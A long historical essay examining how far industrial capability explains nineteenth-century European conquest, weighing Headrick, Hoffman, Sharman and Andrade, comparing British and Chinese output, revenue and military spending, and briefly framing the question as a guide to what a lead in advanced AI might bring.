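# Industrial capability as the source of nineteenth-century European military and imperial dominance, and what it predicts for advanced AI

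## The claim that industry gave Europe its empires

Between about 1800 and 1914, a small group of European states conquered most of Africa and much of Asia. Over the same period those states industrialized, and their mines, mills and railways produced far more per worker than any earlier economy had. Historians have long connected the two developments. In the simplest account, industry gave Europeans the steamships and modern guns they used to take what they wanted. Only parts of this account hold up well.

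The subject has drawn new attention because several companies are now trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most human mental work at or above expert level. A country or company that built it well before the others might gain a lead in production like the one Britain once had over China or India. Nineteenth-century Europe is an obvious case for studying what such a lead can and cannot do.

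### What changed in production

The industrial revolution began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. People had made most things by hand, using muscle, wind and water for power. They now began to make them with machines, increasingly powered by coal. Steam engines first pumped water out of mines, and later drove mills, ships and locomotives. Ironmasters learned to smelt ore with coke, which is baked coal, instead of charcoal, so iron output no longer depended on the supply of wood. Machine tools, such as lathes and boring machines, cut metal to a consistent shape, which let engineers build accurate engines, and eventually accurate gun parts, in large numbers.

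Between the 1750s and the 1830s, machines raised productivity in British cotton spinning by a factor of 300 to 400, according to *The Eclipse of the Non-European World*, a section of Paul Kennedy's 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. Before that, the gap in living standards between Europe and Asia was modest compared with what it later became. Kennedy suggests that an Indian handloom weaver may have earned as much as half of what a European one did, and Asia, with its far larger population, still made more manufactured goods than Europe.

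The Great Divergence is the process by which north-western Europe became much richer and more productive than the rest of the world, especially Asia. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz made the term standard with his 2000 book *The Great Divergence*. Scholars disagree about when the gap began to open, but few doubt that it was very wide by 1900. However, greater wealth and output do not automatically give a country rule over poorer ones.

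### Headrick's argument about means

Daniel Headrick, an American historian of technology, gave the industrial explanation its best-known form in a 1979 article on "the tools of imperialism" and a 1981 book, *The Tools of Empire*. He complained that historians had written at length about why Europeans wanted empires (to spread Christianity, find markets and raw materials, win glory, or get ahead of a rival power) but much less about how Europeans were able to acquire them. Most historians took the technical and financial means for granted, as Headrick (2010) recalled in *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his later book *Power over Peoples*. For example, David Fieldhouse wondered in *Economics and Empire* (1973) why the critical period of imperialism fell in the thirty years after 1880, but did not investigate the means.

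Headrick's own answer starts with the places where European expansion had stalled. Sailing warships dominated the open ocean but could not sail up most rivers or through shallow coastal seas. Malaria and other diseases had kept Europeans out of the African interior for four centuries. On land, Europeans' advantage in weapons, tactics and organization had reached its limits by the early nineteenth century, as the British defeat in Afghanistan and the very heavy French losses in taking Algeria showed.

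New tools then removed these obstacles one at a time. Steam gunboats, small armed vessels that could fight in shallow water, carried naval guns inland along rivers. Regular doses of quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, protected Europeans against malaria. Better rifles let small forces defeat much larger ones. Headrick added the ocean steamship and the telegraph, and described them all as products of the industrial revolution. That description fits quinine less well, since the drug came from chemistry and botany, and industry supplied it in bulk.

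Much of the argument is about cost. Headrick wrote that the revolution in firearms made the late-century expansion possible, and also made it "cheap, easy, and rapid." A government that would never have paid for a ten-year war might well approve an expedition of a few hundred men. Lower cost also affects motives, because people who could not previously afford conquest may start to consider it. Headrick himself counts technological advantage as one of the motives for imperialism as well as one of its means.

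Kennedy puts the case more strongly than Headrick. He argues that the new firearms left peoples with older weapons almost no chance of successful resistance, and that wherever Western armies could deploy machine guns and heavier weapons in open country, "the issue was never in doubt." He allows for exceptions where the terrain was difficult or opponents had acquired modern arms, and both turned out to be common.

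### How much of the world Europeans held

Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914, figures that appear in almost every account of the subject. Kennedy adds a figure of 67 percent for 1878.

Headrick took his two numbers from the third page of Fieldhouse's book, and Fieldhouse gave no source for either. The economic historian Philip Hoffman noticed this and redid the calculation in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). For 1914 he got between 83.0 and 84.4 percent, leaving out Antarctica, so the 1914 figure is sound on its own terms. For 1800 he got between 36 and 51 percent, a wide range because Europeans claimed huge areas of the Americas and of Russian Asia that they did not clearly control. Hoffman kept the figure of 35 percent because it was lower than any of his own estimates, which made it the cautious choice for showing how much Europeans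 held before they had industry.

Hoffman's count of land under European "control" includes Europe itself (8 percent of the world's land), the whole Russian Empire, and former colonies. The 1914 total therefore includes the United States and the republics of Latin America, although no European government ruled them. Without Europe itself, the shares fall to roughly 27 percent in 1800 and 76 percent in 1914, still counting former colonies.

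The literary critic Edward Said wrote in *Culture and Imperialism* (1993) that by 1914 Europe held about 85 percent of the earth "as colonies, protectorates, dependencies, dominions, and commonwealths." Europe held far less than that in those forms. But the land share also leaves out Europeans' power to coerce countries they had not annexed, by force or the threat of it. China and the Ottoman Empire's lands outside Europe fall outside that share, but Peter Turchin points out in a blog post on Hoffman's book that these countries were not truly independent either. Britain, for example, fought the two Opium Wars against China but annexed only a sliver of it.

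The pace of expansion is also less certain than it looks. Said gives a rate of 83,000 square miles a year up to 1878 and 240,000 by 1914, almost a tripling, which would fit with the arrival of new weapons. But the lower rate assumes that Western powers started with the 55 percent of the world they claimed in 1800, and Said reports that they actually held only about 35 percent. If one starts from 35 percent, and takes the world's land without Antarctica as about 52 million square miles, the pace before 1878 comes to more than 200,000 square miles a year, and most of the acceleration disappears. Much of the earlier growth was probably settlers and soldiers taking possession of land that their governments already claimed, in North America for instance.

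Hoffman uses the 1800 figure to argue against the industrial explanation. In 1800 the industrial revolution had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe, yet Europeans already had colonies and fortresses on every inhabited continent, and their armed ships had preyed on Asian trade for three hundred years. In a History News Network interview with the same title as his book, he said that industrialization "fails as an explanation."

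The industrial thesis does fail to explain how European expansion began, but it may still explain what happened after 1800. Hoffman himself says that Europeans made their military technology even deadlier in the nineteenth century. Africa is the best case for the thesis. According to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Colonial Empires*, Europeans controlled about 10 percent of the continent when the second industrial revolution, based on steel, chemicals and electricity, began around 1870, and 90 percent by the end of the century. European control had never grown that fast in the previous four centuries of contact with Africa.

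### Headrick's second thoughts

By 2010 Headrick was worried about how readers were using his earlier book. Many had cited its conclusions, and he saw a temptation to turn a finding about one time and place into a law of history. In *Power over Peoples* he tries to find out whether better tools explain earlier conquests as well as those of the nineteenth century, and whether they would deliver victory today, or whether the nineteenth century was "a fluke, an aberration". The book covers six hundred years instead of one hundred.

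He kept the core of the thesis, writing that technology is now widely recognized as a "necessary, if not sufficient" explanation for the nineteenth-century conquests in Africa and Asia. But he set limits to it before and after that century. He attributed the British conquest of India, most of which came before steam and modern rifles, more to tactics and organization than to weapons, and Portuguese failure in Africa before 1800 to disease. After 1945, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air against opponents with weak air defenses, but insurgents on the ground still defeated them.

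To explain this record, he distinguishes power over nature, which "may be permanent," from power over people, which "is often ephemeral." He defines a superior technology as one that gives its owners more power over nature, letting them travel faster, live longer or kill more efficiently than people without it. Power over other people also depends on how those people respond. They can submit, copy the technology, or find ways of fighting that make it less useful.

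A reviewer for the history journal Connections wrote that Headrick's new book seemed to undermine his old one, but judged the two complementary because steam, medicine and guns helped Western empires to spread without guaranteeing them success. The reviewer also thought that Headrick still gave too little weight to what Indians and Native Americans did to keep European empires going. If Europeans depended on the cooperation of the people they ruled, better machines can explain only part of European rule.

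### Five links between factories and empire

Headrick's distinction can be made finer. Between a country's factories and its empire lie five separate things, which people often run together:

1. Production: how much the country can make, in total or per person.
2. Weapons and transport: whether it turns that output into guns, ships, railways and medicines, and gets them to where the fighting is.
3. Victory in battle: whether its forces win when they meet an enemy.
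4. Control of territory: whether it can then collect taxes and enforce orders in the places it has won.
5. Lasting rule: whether it can go on doing so for generations.

Each of these needs its own evidence, because one can hold while another fails. Europeans had the world's best armed ships while Asia still made more goods than Europe did, so a lead in weapons does not require a lead in production. Good weapons did not always bring easy victories. Kennedy notes that the Sikhs and the Algerians, who had adopted newer weapons and tactics, resisted far more strongly in the 1840s than other opponents did.

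Military victory did not give Britain control of Afghanistan. A British army took Kabul in 1839, but almost the whole garrison died on its retreat in the winter of 1842. Britain did control India, but its rule did not last. Said quotes an estimate that in the 1930s some 4,000 British civil servants, 60,000 soldiers and 90,000 civilians lived among 300 million people, or about one Briton for every two thousand Indians. Firepower alone cannot have held India with so few Britons there. British rule was over by the end of 1947, although Britain was still much more industrial than India.

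The claim that industry gave Europe its empires therefore needs evidence at each step, and a lopsided battle is evidence only about the fighting.

### Other explanations

Historians have offered several other explanations for European dominance, most of which are compatible with Headrick's because they address different steps in the causal chain. Hoffman argues that Europeans had been improving guns, warships, fortresses, drill and supply since the late Middle Ages, and that these improvements won them their first empires. He attributes this military skill in turn to state finance. European rulers spent enormous sums on war, while the palace of Versailles cost Louis XIV less than 2 percent of his tax revenue. Other historians stress local allies and institutions, and Robert Gildea, in *Empires of the Mind*, describes European empires as often "parasitic" on existing ones such as the Mughal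 Empire in India. A final explanation is that Europeans faced weak opponents, who were often already divided when they arrived. The Spanish conqueror Francisco Pizarro, for example, reached Peru in 1532, just as a civil war among the Incas was ending.

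## How large the gap in production and power was, 1750–1913

Production is the first of the five links between factories and empire, and the date when Britain overtook China depends greatly on how economic historians measure production. Britain passed China in income per person around 1400 and in total manufacturing output around 1860, but by 1913 it had still not passed China in total GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Britain defeated China in two wars between 1839 and 1860, so these measures cannot all be equally good guides to coercive power.

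### Manufacturing

Most accounts of the gap in manufacturing output between industrial and non-industrial countries rely on estimates that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982. Macmillan's textbook *A History of Western Society* reprints his figures for output per person, and Kennedy reprints his estimates of shares of world output up to 1900.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
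|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, Britain (Britain in 1900 = 100) | 10 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 115 |
| Output per person, China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Output per person, India | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of world output, Britain (%) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| Share of world output, China (%) | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Share of world output, India (%) | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

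In 1750 the average person in Britain manufactured only a quarter more than the average person in China. By 1860 the ratio was sixteen to one, and by 1913 it was thirty-eight to one. Britain's lead over Asia was still growing after 1880, but its share of world manufacturing fell because other Western countries were catching up. By 1913 the United States manufactured more per person than Britain did.

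The early Asian figures are the weakest. Nobody counted what Chinese and Indian villagers spun, wove and forged in 1750, so Bairoch's very large Asian shares for that year come mostly from multiplying a guess at output per person by a huge population. Rounding also matters, because India's 1 for 1900, against Britain's 100, could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, which puts British output per person at about 70 to 200 times India's.

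Angus Maddison (1983) disputed Bairoch's view that Europeans in the mid-eighteenth century lived worse than people elsewhere. In *A Comparison of Levels of GDP Per Capita in Developed and Developing Countries*, he thought the evidence favored the older view that the West was already well ahead by then, and that Bairoch probably overstated the modern gap. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018)
 provide a newer series for China in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*. Dividing their figures for industrial output by their figures for population gives almost no change per person between 1750 and 1830, where Bairoch has a fall of a quarter. If they are right, British industrial output per person in 1830 was about three times China's, rather than four times as Bairoch's figures imply. An error of that size would make little difference to the gap in 1860 or 1900.

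### Income and the date of the Great Divergence

Manufacturing was a small part of the Chinese economy. In 1840 industry made up about 8 percent of it and agriculture 66 percent, according to *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021), which revises their earlier work. Historians compare whole economies using GDP, usually in "international dollars", which adjust for price differences between countries and over time.

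Maddison produced the first long-run GDP estimates for most of the world, and the Maddison Project now maintains them. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) repeats the project's warning that no official statistics from before 1900 fully cover the components of GDP, and that even large bureaucratic states such as China rarely collected the data historians need. Maddison assumed that Chinese income stayed at $600 a person (in 1990 prices) for centuries until the mid-1800s.

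Broadberry and colleagues replaced that assumption with data. They estimated farm output for each decade from the area of cultivated land and grain yields, added series for other activities, including salt, iron, textiles and trade, and worked backwards from a benchmark for 1840. In their revised figures, Chinese income per person was about 66 percent of the British level in 1700, 42 percent in 1750, 31 percent in 1800 and 24 percent in 1840.

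The fall in Chinese income per person did slightly more to open this gap than the rise in British income per person. Between 1700 and 1840, British income per person rose by about 60 percent and Chinese income per person fell by about 40 percent. China's total output grew by almost three quarters over the same years, but its population tripled, and neither farmland nor yields kept up.

These averages do not show when the Great Divergence began, because China was so much larger than any European country. In 1700 China had about 138 million people and the Netherlands had 1.9 million. It is fairer to compare the richest part of Europe with the richest part of China, the Yangzi Delta around modern Shanghai. In *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry and Zhai (2025) use a new series that Zhai built from local records. They find that Britain overtook the Delta only at the very end of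 the seventeenth century, and they date the divergence to about 1700. Pomeranz originally dated it to around 1800 but has since moved his date earlier, to the eighteenth century.

Peter Solar's *China's GDP* (2021) disputes the Chinese series. Solar noticed that its first version had an implausible figure for government spending, which reached 35 percent of the economy at one point in the fifteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues accepted that they had mistakenly counted the expenses of the royal family along with the pay of soldiers and officials. Correcting this lowered Chinese income under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) by about 14 percent on average but barely changed the figures after 1690. Solar has a more serious doubt about the peak in Chinese income around 1700. If that peak is not real, he argues, the divergence may go back to the sixteenth century. His follow-up, *China, Europe,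 and the Great Divergence: Further Concerns*, returns to the underlying population figures.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone dates the divergence to after 1800, which may be too late. Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that Goldstone treats two kinds of early growth as the same. In most places, growth was followed by a decline that wiped out the gains, while in Britain and the Netherlands income held steady after each rise until the next one.

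An opening date of about 1700 for the income gap between Europe and China best fits the current evidence, though this depends on China's population at the time. If that date is right, the gap opened well before steam power could have contributed to it. The gap in manufacturing came later and grew much larger.

### Measures of national power

Political scientists have tried to combine production with other resources in a single number. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset covering 1816 to 2022. It has six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. A state's score is the simple average of its shares of the six totals for all states in the dataset.

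Three of the index's six components, total population, urban population and number of soldiers, tend to be large in any country with a lot of people. A state with a third of the world's people, city dwellers and soldiers, but no modern iron industry, hardly any coal and a tiny military budget, would score about 17 percent. A state with only 2 percent of the people, city dwellers and soldiers, but a third of the iron, energy and military spending, would score about 18 percent. The index therefore overstates the power of China under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1912. It also does not cover China during the First Opium War, because the project does not count China as a member of the state system until 1860.

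A single component can have a large effect on a state's score. An early version of the data listed 15.2 million Russian soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million, and this typing error more than doubled Russia's score. Correlates of War also warns users that data quality varies greatly from state to state and year to year.

The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a different measure in his 2018 article "The Power of Nations". He argued that the usual indicators add up a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A poor country with a large population uses up most of what it makes. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per person. One of his cases is Britain against China from 1839, when China kept losing despite having by far the bigger economy.

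GDP is population times income per person, so Beckley's product is population times income per person squared:

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = population × (income per person)²

If power is measured as GDP multiplied by GDP per person, a country with a quarter of its rival's income per person needs sixteen times as many people to match it. The argument about costs doesn't require income per person to be exactly squared, so the measure is best treated as a rule of thumb. *Correspondence* (Pomeroy and Beckley, 2019) is a later exchange about it in the same journal.

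### Britain and China compared

In Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, Britain's GDP rose from $36 billion in 1820 to $100 billion in 1870, while China's fell from $229 billion to $190 billion. Over the same period, the population of Britain, including Ireland, grew from about 21 million to 31 million, and China's fell from 381 million to 358 million. Income per person therefore rose from about $1,710 to $3,190 in Britain and fell from about $600 to $530 in China. The 1840 figures in the table below come from Broadberry and colleagues and exclude Ireland.

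| China's level when Britain's = 1 | 1820 | 1840 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total GDP | 6.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| GDP per person | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

China had a larger total GDP than Britain during both Opium Wars but lost both. Britain had the higher GDP per person, which fits the outcome, but this measure ignores a country's size. In 1850, income per person in the Netherlands was 80 percent of Britain's, yet China had much less reason to fear the Dutch than the British.

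Beckley's product does better than total GDP, but it narrowly favours the wrong side in the First Opium War, since China's score was still about a quarter higher than Britain's in 1840. By 1850 Britain's income per person was five times China's. The product squares that ratio to twenty-five, which outweighed China's population of about twenty times Britain's. Britain therefore overtook China on this measure in the 1840s, before the Second Opium War of 1856–60.

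The finding that China led in 1820 seems safe, since the 2018 update of Maddison's figures, quoted by the blog Northern Economist, also puts China ahead, by about 1.2 to 1. The result for 1840 is less certain because it depends heavily on how one converts Chinese money. Broadberry and colleagues use a rate based on what money could buy, because food was cheap in China. If one uses the silver exchange rate instead, Chinese income per person falls from 24 to 15 percent of the British level, and Beckley's product puts Britain ahead by two to one.

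The rate based on prices is clearly the right one for comparing living standards, but less clearly right for comparing military power, because navies need iron as well as food. In the same price data, a pound of iron cost more than three times as much silver in China as in Britain. Valuing Chinese output at the price of a whole basket of goods therefore makes China look better able to build gunboats than it was.

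Still, Britain won the First Opium War easily, and its advantage over China was larger than economic comparisons suggest at any reasonable exchange rate.

### What the state could collect

Output adds to coercive power only if a government can collect some of it and spend it on force. China had a larger total GDP than Britain, but Britain led by a much wider margin in the output its government could collect and spend this way.

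The British government took in roughly £52 million in 1840, around a tenth of national output. The Qing treasury recorded revenue of about 40 million taels of silver a year, worth about £12 million at the silver exchange rate and less than 1 percent of China's GDP. Actual revenue was higher, because local officials collected surcharges that never appeared in the central accounts. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that government made up 2.1 percent of the Chinese economy in 1840, which would be about £35 million. Even that is only about two-thirds of what Britain raised, from some fifteen times as many people.

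The Qing state had also been shrinking. In the same estimates, government's share of the economy was 7.4 percent in 1690. Allowing for economic growth, this implies that real spending on soldiers and officials fell by about half between 1690 and 1840, while the population nearly tripled. These early figures are rough, but data errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

Military budgets followed revenue. Britain spent about £14 million on its army and navy in 1840. The usual estimates for the Qing are about 20 million taels, or £6 million, for some 800,000 soldiers, or less than £8 each. Britain spent perhaps ten times as much per soldier or sailor. Chinese soldiers could live on less, so the difference in what the money bought was smaller, but it was still large, and comparing the number of soldiers doesn't show it.

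Revenue and military spending come closest of the national totals to explaining the first war, because they measure the second of the five links, or at least the money available for it. GDP measures only the first link.

### What national totals leave out

A country's total output indicates its power only if a single government can draw on it. Maddison estimates that India's GDP in 1820 was about three times Britain's, and Bairoch estimates that India produced almost a quarter of the world's manufactures in 1750, but no single government controlled that output. The Mughal Empire was breaking up into rival states by the mid-eighteenth century, and each relied on its own revenue and army when it faced the British or made deals with them.

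Some political scientists also lower their estimates of a state's strength according to how many days its forces need to reach the fighting. By that measure, faster ships make a country stronger abroad even if its factories produce no more. Britain would rate as weaker in China, which was months from London by sail, unless part of its force could come from India.

Totals also don't measure how thinly a country has to spread its forces. The Qing army was mostly garrisoned across an empire larger than Europe, where it had to guard frontiers and put down rebellions, and its troops moved between provinces on foot or by canal. Britain had commitments all over the world too, but its navy could gather ships from several of them and send them to one place. To take a Chinese port, the British had to be stronger than its garrison and any reinforcements that could march there before the fighting ended,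 rather than match all 800,000 Qing soldiers.

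## European military strength before steam, 1500–1830

Europeans had armed ships and fortresses overseas long before they had factories, but historians dispute whether they also had a general military advantage over Asians and Africans in those centuries.

### Hoffman's tournament model

Hoffman believes the edge was real and that it grew out of Europe's own wars. He models those wars as a tournament in which two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory, trade, glory or victory over an enemy of the faith. To fight at all, each ruler pays a fixed cost b, for things like tax offices and dockyards. Each then chooses an amount of military effort, z₁ or z₂, and pays c₁ or c₂ per unit. That cost is largely political, because it depends on how strongly subjects resist being taxed. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler's expected gain is:

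P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected prize. The second ruler does the same, which gives two conditions:

P × z₂ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₁

P × z₁ ÷ (z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

Adding the two conditions together gives P ÷ (z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂, and therefore:

total effort = z₁ + z₂ = P ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Effort is high when the prize is large and both rulers can raise money cheaply. The fixed cost does not affect the level of effort in a war, but it determines whether there is one. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and effort costs each ruler 1 per unit. Total effort is then 50. Each ruler spends 25, wins half the time, and can expect to gain 25 before the fixed cost. If effort costs the second ruler 3 per unit, total effort falls to 25 and his expected gain falls to about 6. With a fixed cost of 10, he would stay out and there would be no war.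 Frequent war therefore requires rivals who can raise money about equally easily.

Hoffman then adds learning. Rulers and their officers found out what worked by fighting, so each unit of effort gave them another chance to find a better gun, drill or supply system. If both sides can copy the best of what either has learned, the next war starts from a higher level. Improvement depends on total effort, so rulers learn little from frequent but cheap wars. They must also spend the money on gunpowder weapons, since older arms such as war galleys had little room left for improvement.

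Hoffman argues that Western Europe met all these conditions and that the other large powers of Europe and Asia did not meet them for long. China spent heavily on defense against nomads and taxed lightly. England's central government collected about three times as much tax per person as China's in 1578, measured in silver, and about twenty-five times as much by 1776. Copying was also easy within Europe. Emperor Charles V banned Nuremberg's gunsmiths from selling to his enemy, the king of France, but they continued to do so.

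The model takes Europe's politics as given, and Hoffman accepts that it cannot explain why no single ruler conquered the continent. Such a conquest would have ended the tournament and the learning it produced. Eloranta (2016), an economic historian who admires the book, thinks it also understates the importance of how states paid for their wars. Britain and the Netherlands could borrow from their own merchants at low interest, which gave them a large advantage by the end of the eighteenth century.

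### Cheaper pistols and faster fire

The model predicts that Europeans would become steadily better at making guns, and gun prices suggest that they did. Between 1556 and 1706, the price of a pistol in England fell by a factor of six relative to the price of a spade. Smiths made both from iron and wood, so cheaper materials cannot easily explain such a large fall. Gunmakers were probably making more pistols with the same labor and materials.

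Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, used weapon prices to estimate rates of productivity growth. He compared each weapon's price first with the cost of the labor, capital and materials used to make it, and then with the price of a simple civilian product (spades in England, nails in France).

| Weapon | Period | Growth judged by input costs (% a year) | Growth judged by a civilian product (% a year) |
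|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Large sectors of preindustrial economies rarely raised their productivity by more than 0.1 percent a year over the long run. At 1.1 percent a year, gunmakers would produce about five times as much from the same inputs after 150 years. The samples are small, with only twelve prices for pistols and seven for English muskets, and the French musket figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the method misses improvements in quality, since it counts a flintlock, which made its own spark, as the same product as the older matchlock, which a soldier fired with a smoldering cord.

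Soldiers also learned to use guns better. In the early seventeenth century about 40 percent of French infantrymen carried firearms and the rest carried pikes. A matchlock fired about once a minute and misfired half the time. By 1750 every man had a flintlock with a bayonet, which fired three times a minute and misfired a third of the time. Successful shots per infantryman rose tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 a minute. Giving every man a gun accounts for a factor of 2.5, faster loading for 3, and fewer misfires for 1.33. These are round numbers for trained troops, and they leave out accuracy, which was poor.

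Military progress in Europe gave Europeans an edge over Asians only if Asian armies improved more slowly, and the price evidence for that is thin. Around 1620, muskets cost three to nine times as much relative to food in China as in England or France. But food was cheap in China, and an ordinary Chinese matchlock cost only about twice as much in silver as an English musket. Hoffman puts more weight on the direction of trade. European guns, gunners and cannon founders went to Asia, and few went the other way. By one estimate, 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were working in India in 1565.

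### Sharman's reply

In *Empires of the Weak*, the Cambridge international relations scholar J. C. Sharman (2019) doubts that Europe's progress mattered much outside Europe. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. They conquered the Americas with the help of disease. In Asia and Africa they survived by deferring to strong local rulers, and they dominated the sea "by default", because those rulers cared mostly about land.

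Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* points out that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas had neither large drilled armies nor the bureaucracies that paid for them. According to the usual theory of a "military revolution", guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to create both. The large armies stayed in Europe, and the expeditions were made up of a few hundred adventurers or company employees. When European states did send large armies overseas, they often lost. Asian Review of Books notes their failures in North Africa, where Morocco destroyed a Portuguese army in 1578 and killed the king who led it.

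Europeans' limited power in Asia supports Sharman's argument. In the seventeenth century they ruled little of Asia beyond the Philippines, parts of Java and a few of the Spice Islands, according to a Macmillan world history textbook. Siam expelled the French in 1688. The English East India Company, which had its own troops, went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686. It lost, begged the emperor's pardon and paid a fine to get its trading rights back.

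Part of the disagreement comes from Hoffman's definition of "gunpowder technology", which covers everything that made victory more likely, including training, supply and administration. By that definition, the winning side almost always had the better technology, so European victories are not independent evidence for his theory. His price data avoid this problem because they don't depend on who won. But they measure how well Europeans made guns, while Sharman's cases concern victory in battle and control of territory.

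### China's parity and the gap after 1750

Tonio Andrade, a historian at Emory University, takes a position between the two in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). He finds that China kept up with Europe in most respects until the mid-eighteenth century, when a "Great Military Divergence" began.

Andrade's account of the first clashes between the Chinese and the Portuguese, retold in *The Age of Gunpowder* (Bryan, 2016), shows how quickly the Chinese could catch up. In 1521 a Chinese fleet attacked Portuguese ships off Guangzhou and was astonished by the power of their guns. The Chinese commander, Wang Hong, found men who knew the foreign weapons and had them cast some. When another Portuguese fleet arrived in 1522, the Chinese cannon seemed much more powerful, and far fewer Portuguese escaped. Andrade thinks these cannon were very likely, though not certainly, copies of Western guns. He also explains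 that the Chinese had not developed heavy siege artillery themselves because their cities had earthen walls far thicker than those of European castles. Cannon could do little against such walls, so Chinese gunners preferred light weapons for use against people.

Andrade attributes the later military gap between China and Europe to peace in China. He counted wars in both and found them about equally frequent from 1300 to 1750. He argues that China then had a "Great Qing Peace" until 1839, while Europeans kept fighting each other and learning from their wars.

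Jeremy Black, a military historian who reviewed the book for World History Connected, replies that this peace never happened. China's invasions of Burma in the 1760s failed so badly that one of its best generals killed himself. A war in the mountains of Jinchuan, on the edge of Tibet, then required more than 200,000 troops and 60 million taels of silver. China failed in Vietnam in 1788–89 and succeeded in Nepal soon afterwards. Putting down the White Lotus rebellion of 1796–1805 cost 120 million taels, about three times the Qing treasury's recorded revenue for 1840. Black adds that Europe also had long periods of peace, and that if war alone produced innovation, Central Asia should have had some of the most advanced armies.

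Black's list of wars makes it hard to call the period a peace, but it is weaker evidence against Andrade's dates, because none of these opponents forced China to build better warships or match European field artillery. Central Asia is also compatible with Hoffman's model, which requires rich rivals who use guns against each other. Armies there relied on cavalry, and rulers could not raise as much money as European kings. China had many enemies after 1750, but it had no rivals who met the model's conditions.

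Andrade's account also suggests that industry made European weapons harder to copy. China seems to have copied Portuguese guns within about a year in the 1520s, and in the seventeenth century Chinese cannon makers produced good cannon from designs in books that Jesuit missionaries owned. After the First Opium War, Chinese reformers wanted steamships and modern artillery but lacked the lathes and other precision tools needed to make them. China needed some industry of its own before it could copy a steamship, whereas skilled craftsmen had been enough to copy a bronze cannon.

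### The conquest of India without steam

India is the hardest case for the industrial explanation, because the British conquered most of it before they had used steamships in war. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company troops to victory over the ruler of Bengal's army of perhaps 50,000. By 1818 the Company had beaten Mysore in the south and the Marathas in the center and west, and was the dominant power in most of the subcontinent. The Company's soldiers, most of them Indian, fought with muskets much like those of 1750. They marched, and bullocks pulled their guns and supplies.

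British success in India is also hard to square with Sharman's argument. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* summarizes him as dating Europe's superiority over the Asian empires to the Industrial Revolution, starting in 1760. Plassey was fought three years earlier, and James Watt's improved steam engine did not go on sale until 1776. StrategyPage finds most of the book convincing but objects that Sharman never properly explains Britain's success in India.

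Better weapons do not explain the East India Company's conquests in India very well. Clive won at Plassey largely because he had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, who kept much of the army out of the fight. The Company's opponents soon hired European officers and cast good cannon of their own. A Company army surrendered to the Marathas in 1779, and Mysore destroyed another force of nearly 4,000 men the following year. When Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, defeated the Marathas at Assaye in 1803, their artillery helped to kill or wound about 1,600 of his men.

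Money probably mattered more. In 1765, after a more decisive victory at Buxar, the Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. It could then pay its soldiers regularly, replace an army it had lost and borrow from Indian bankers, while many of its rivals had trouble paying their troops. In terms of Hoffman's model, Bengal's revenue lowered the Company's cost per unit of effort. The Company also had the drill, officers and light field guns that Europe's wars had produced. Hoffman considers these the main European contribution to Indian battlefields in this period.

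Britain was already richer per person than any large Asian country, and its taxes and credit paid for the navy that kept the French from reinforcing the East India Company's enemies. Daudin (2016), in a review of Hoffman's book, calls conquest "the sibling rather than the mother" of modern economic growth. In Hoffman's account, the same institutions produced both. Britain's strength in India before 1818 came mainly from the commerce and public finance that preceded its factories, and little from the factories themselves.

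### The sea, the battlefield and the interior

Europeans had long held a large advantage at sea. Between 1588 and 1680, the English navy's firepower grew by about 0.4 percent a year relative to the men and ships it used. Experience also helped. A study that Hoffman cites finds that, for the same amount of fighting, a British captain's chance of dying in battle fell from 16 percent in 1670–90 to 0.1 percent in 1790–1810. In the late eighteenth century, the navy covered its hulls with copper, which made ships nearly 20 percent faster and reduced repair time enough to enlarge the usable fleet by perhaps a third. Industry was already contributing, since the French had to import British workers and machines to roll the copper.

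Europe's lead at sea also depended partly on motive. Sharman finds in *Gunboat Diplomacy* that non-Western powers with equivalent ships almost never used them on a large scale to win trade, while Europeans did so constantly. The European advantage could disappear near the coast of a strong state, as it did for the Portuguese in 1522 and for the Dutch in 1662, when the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong drove them out of Taiwan.

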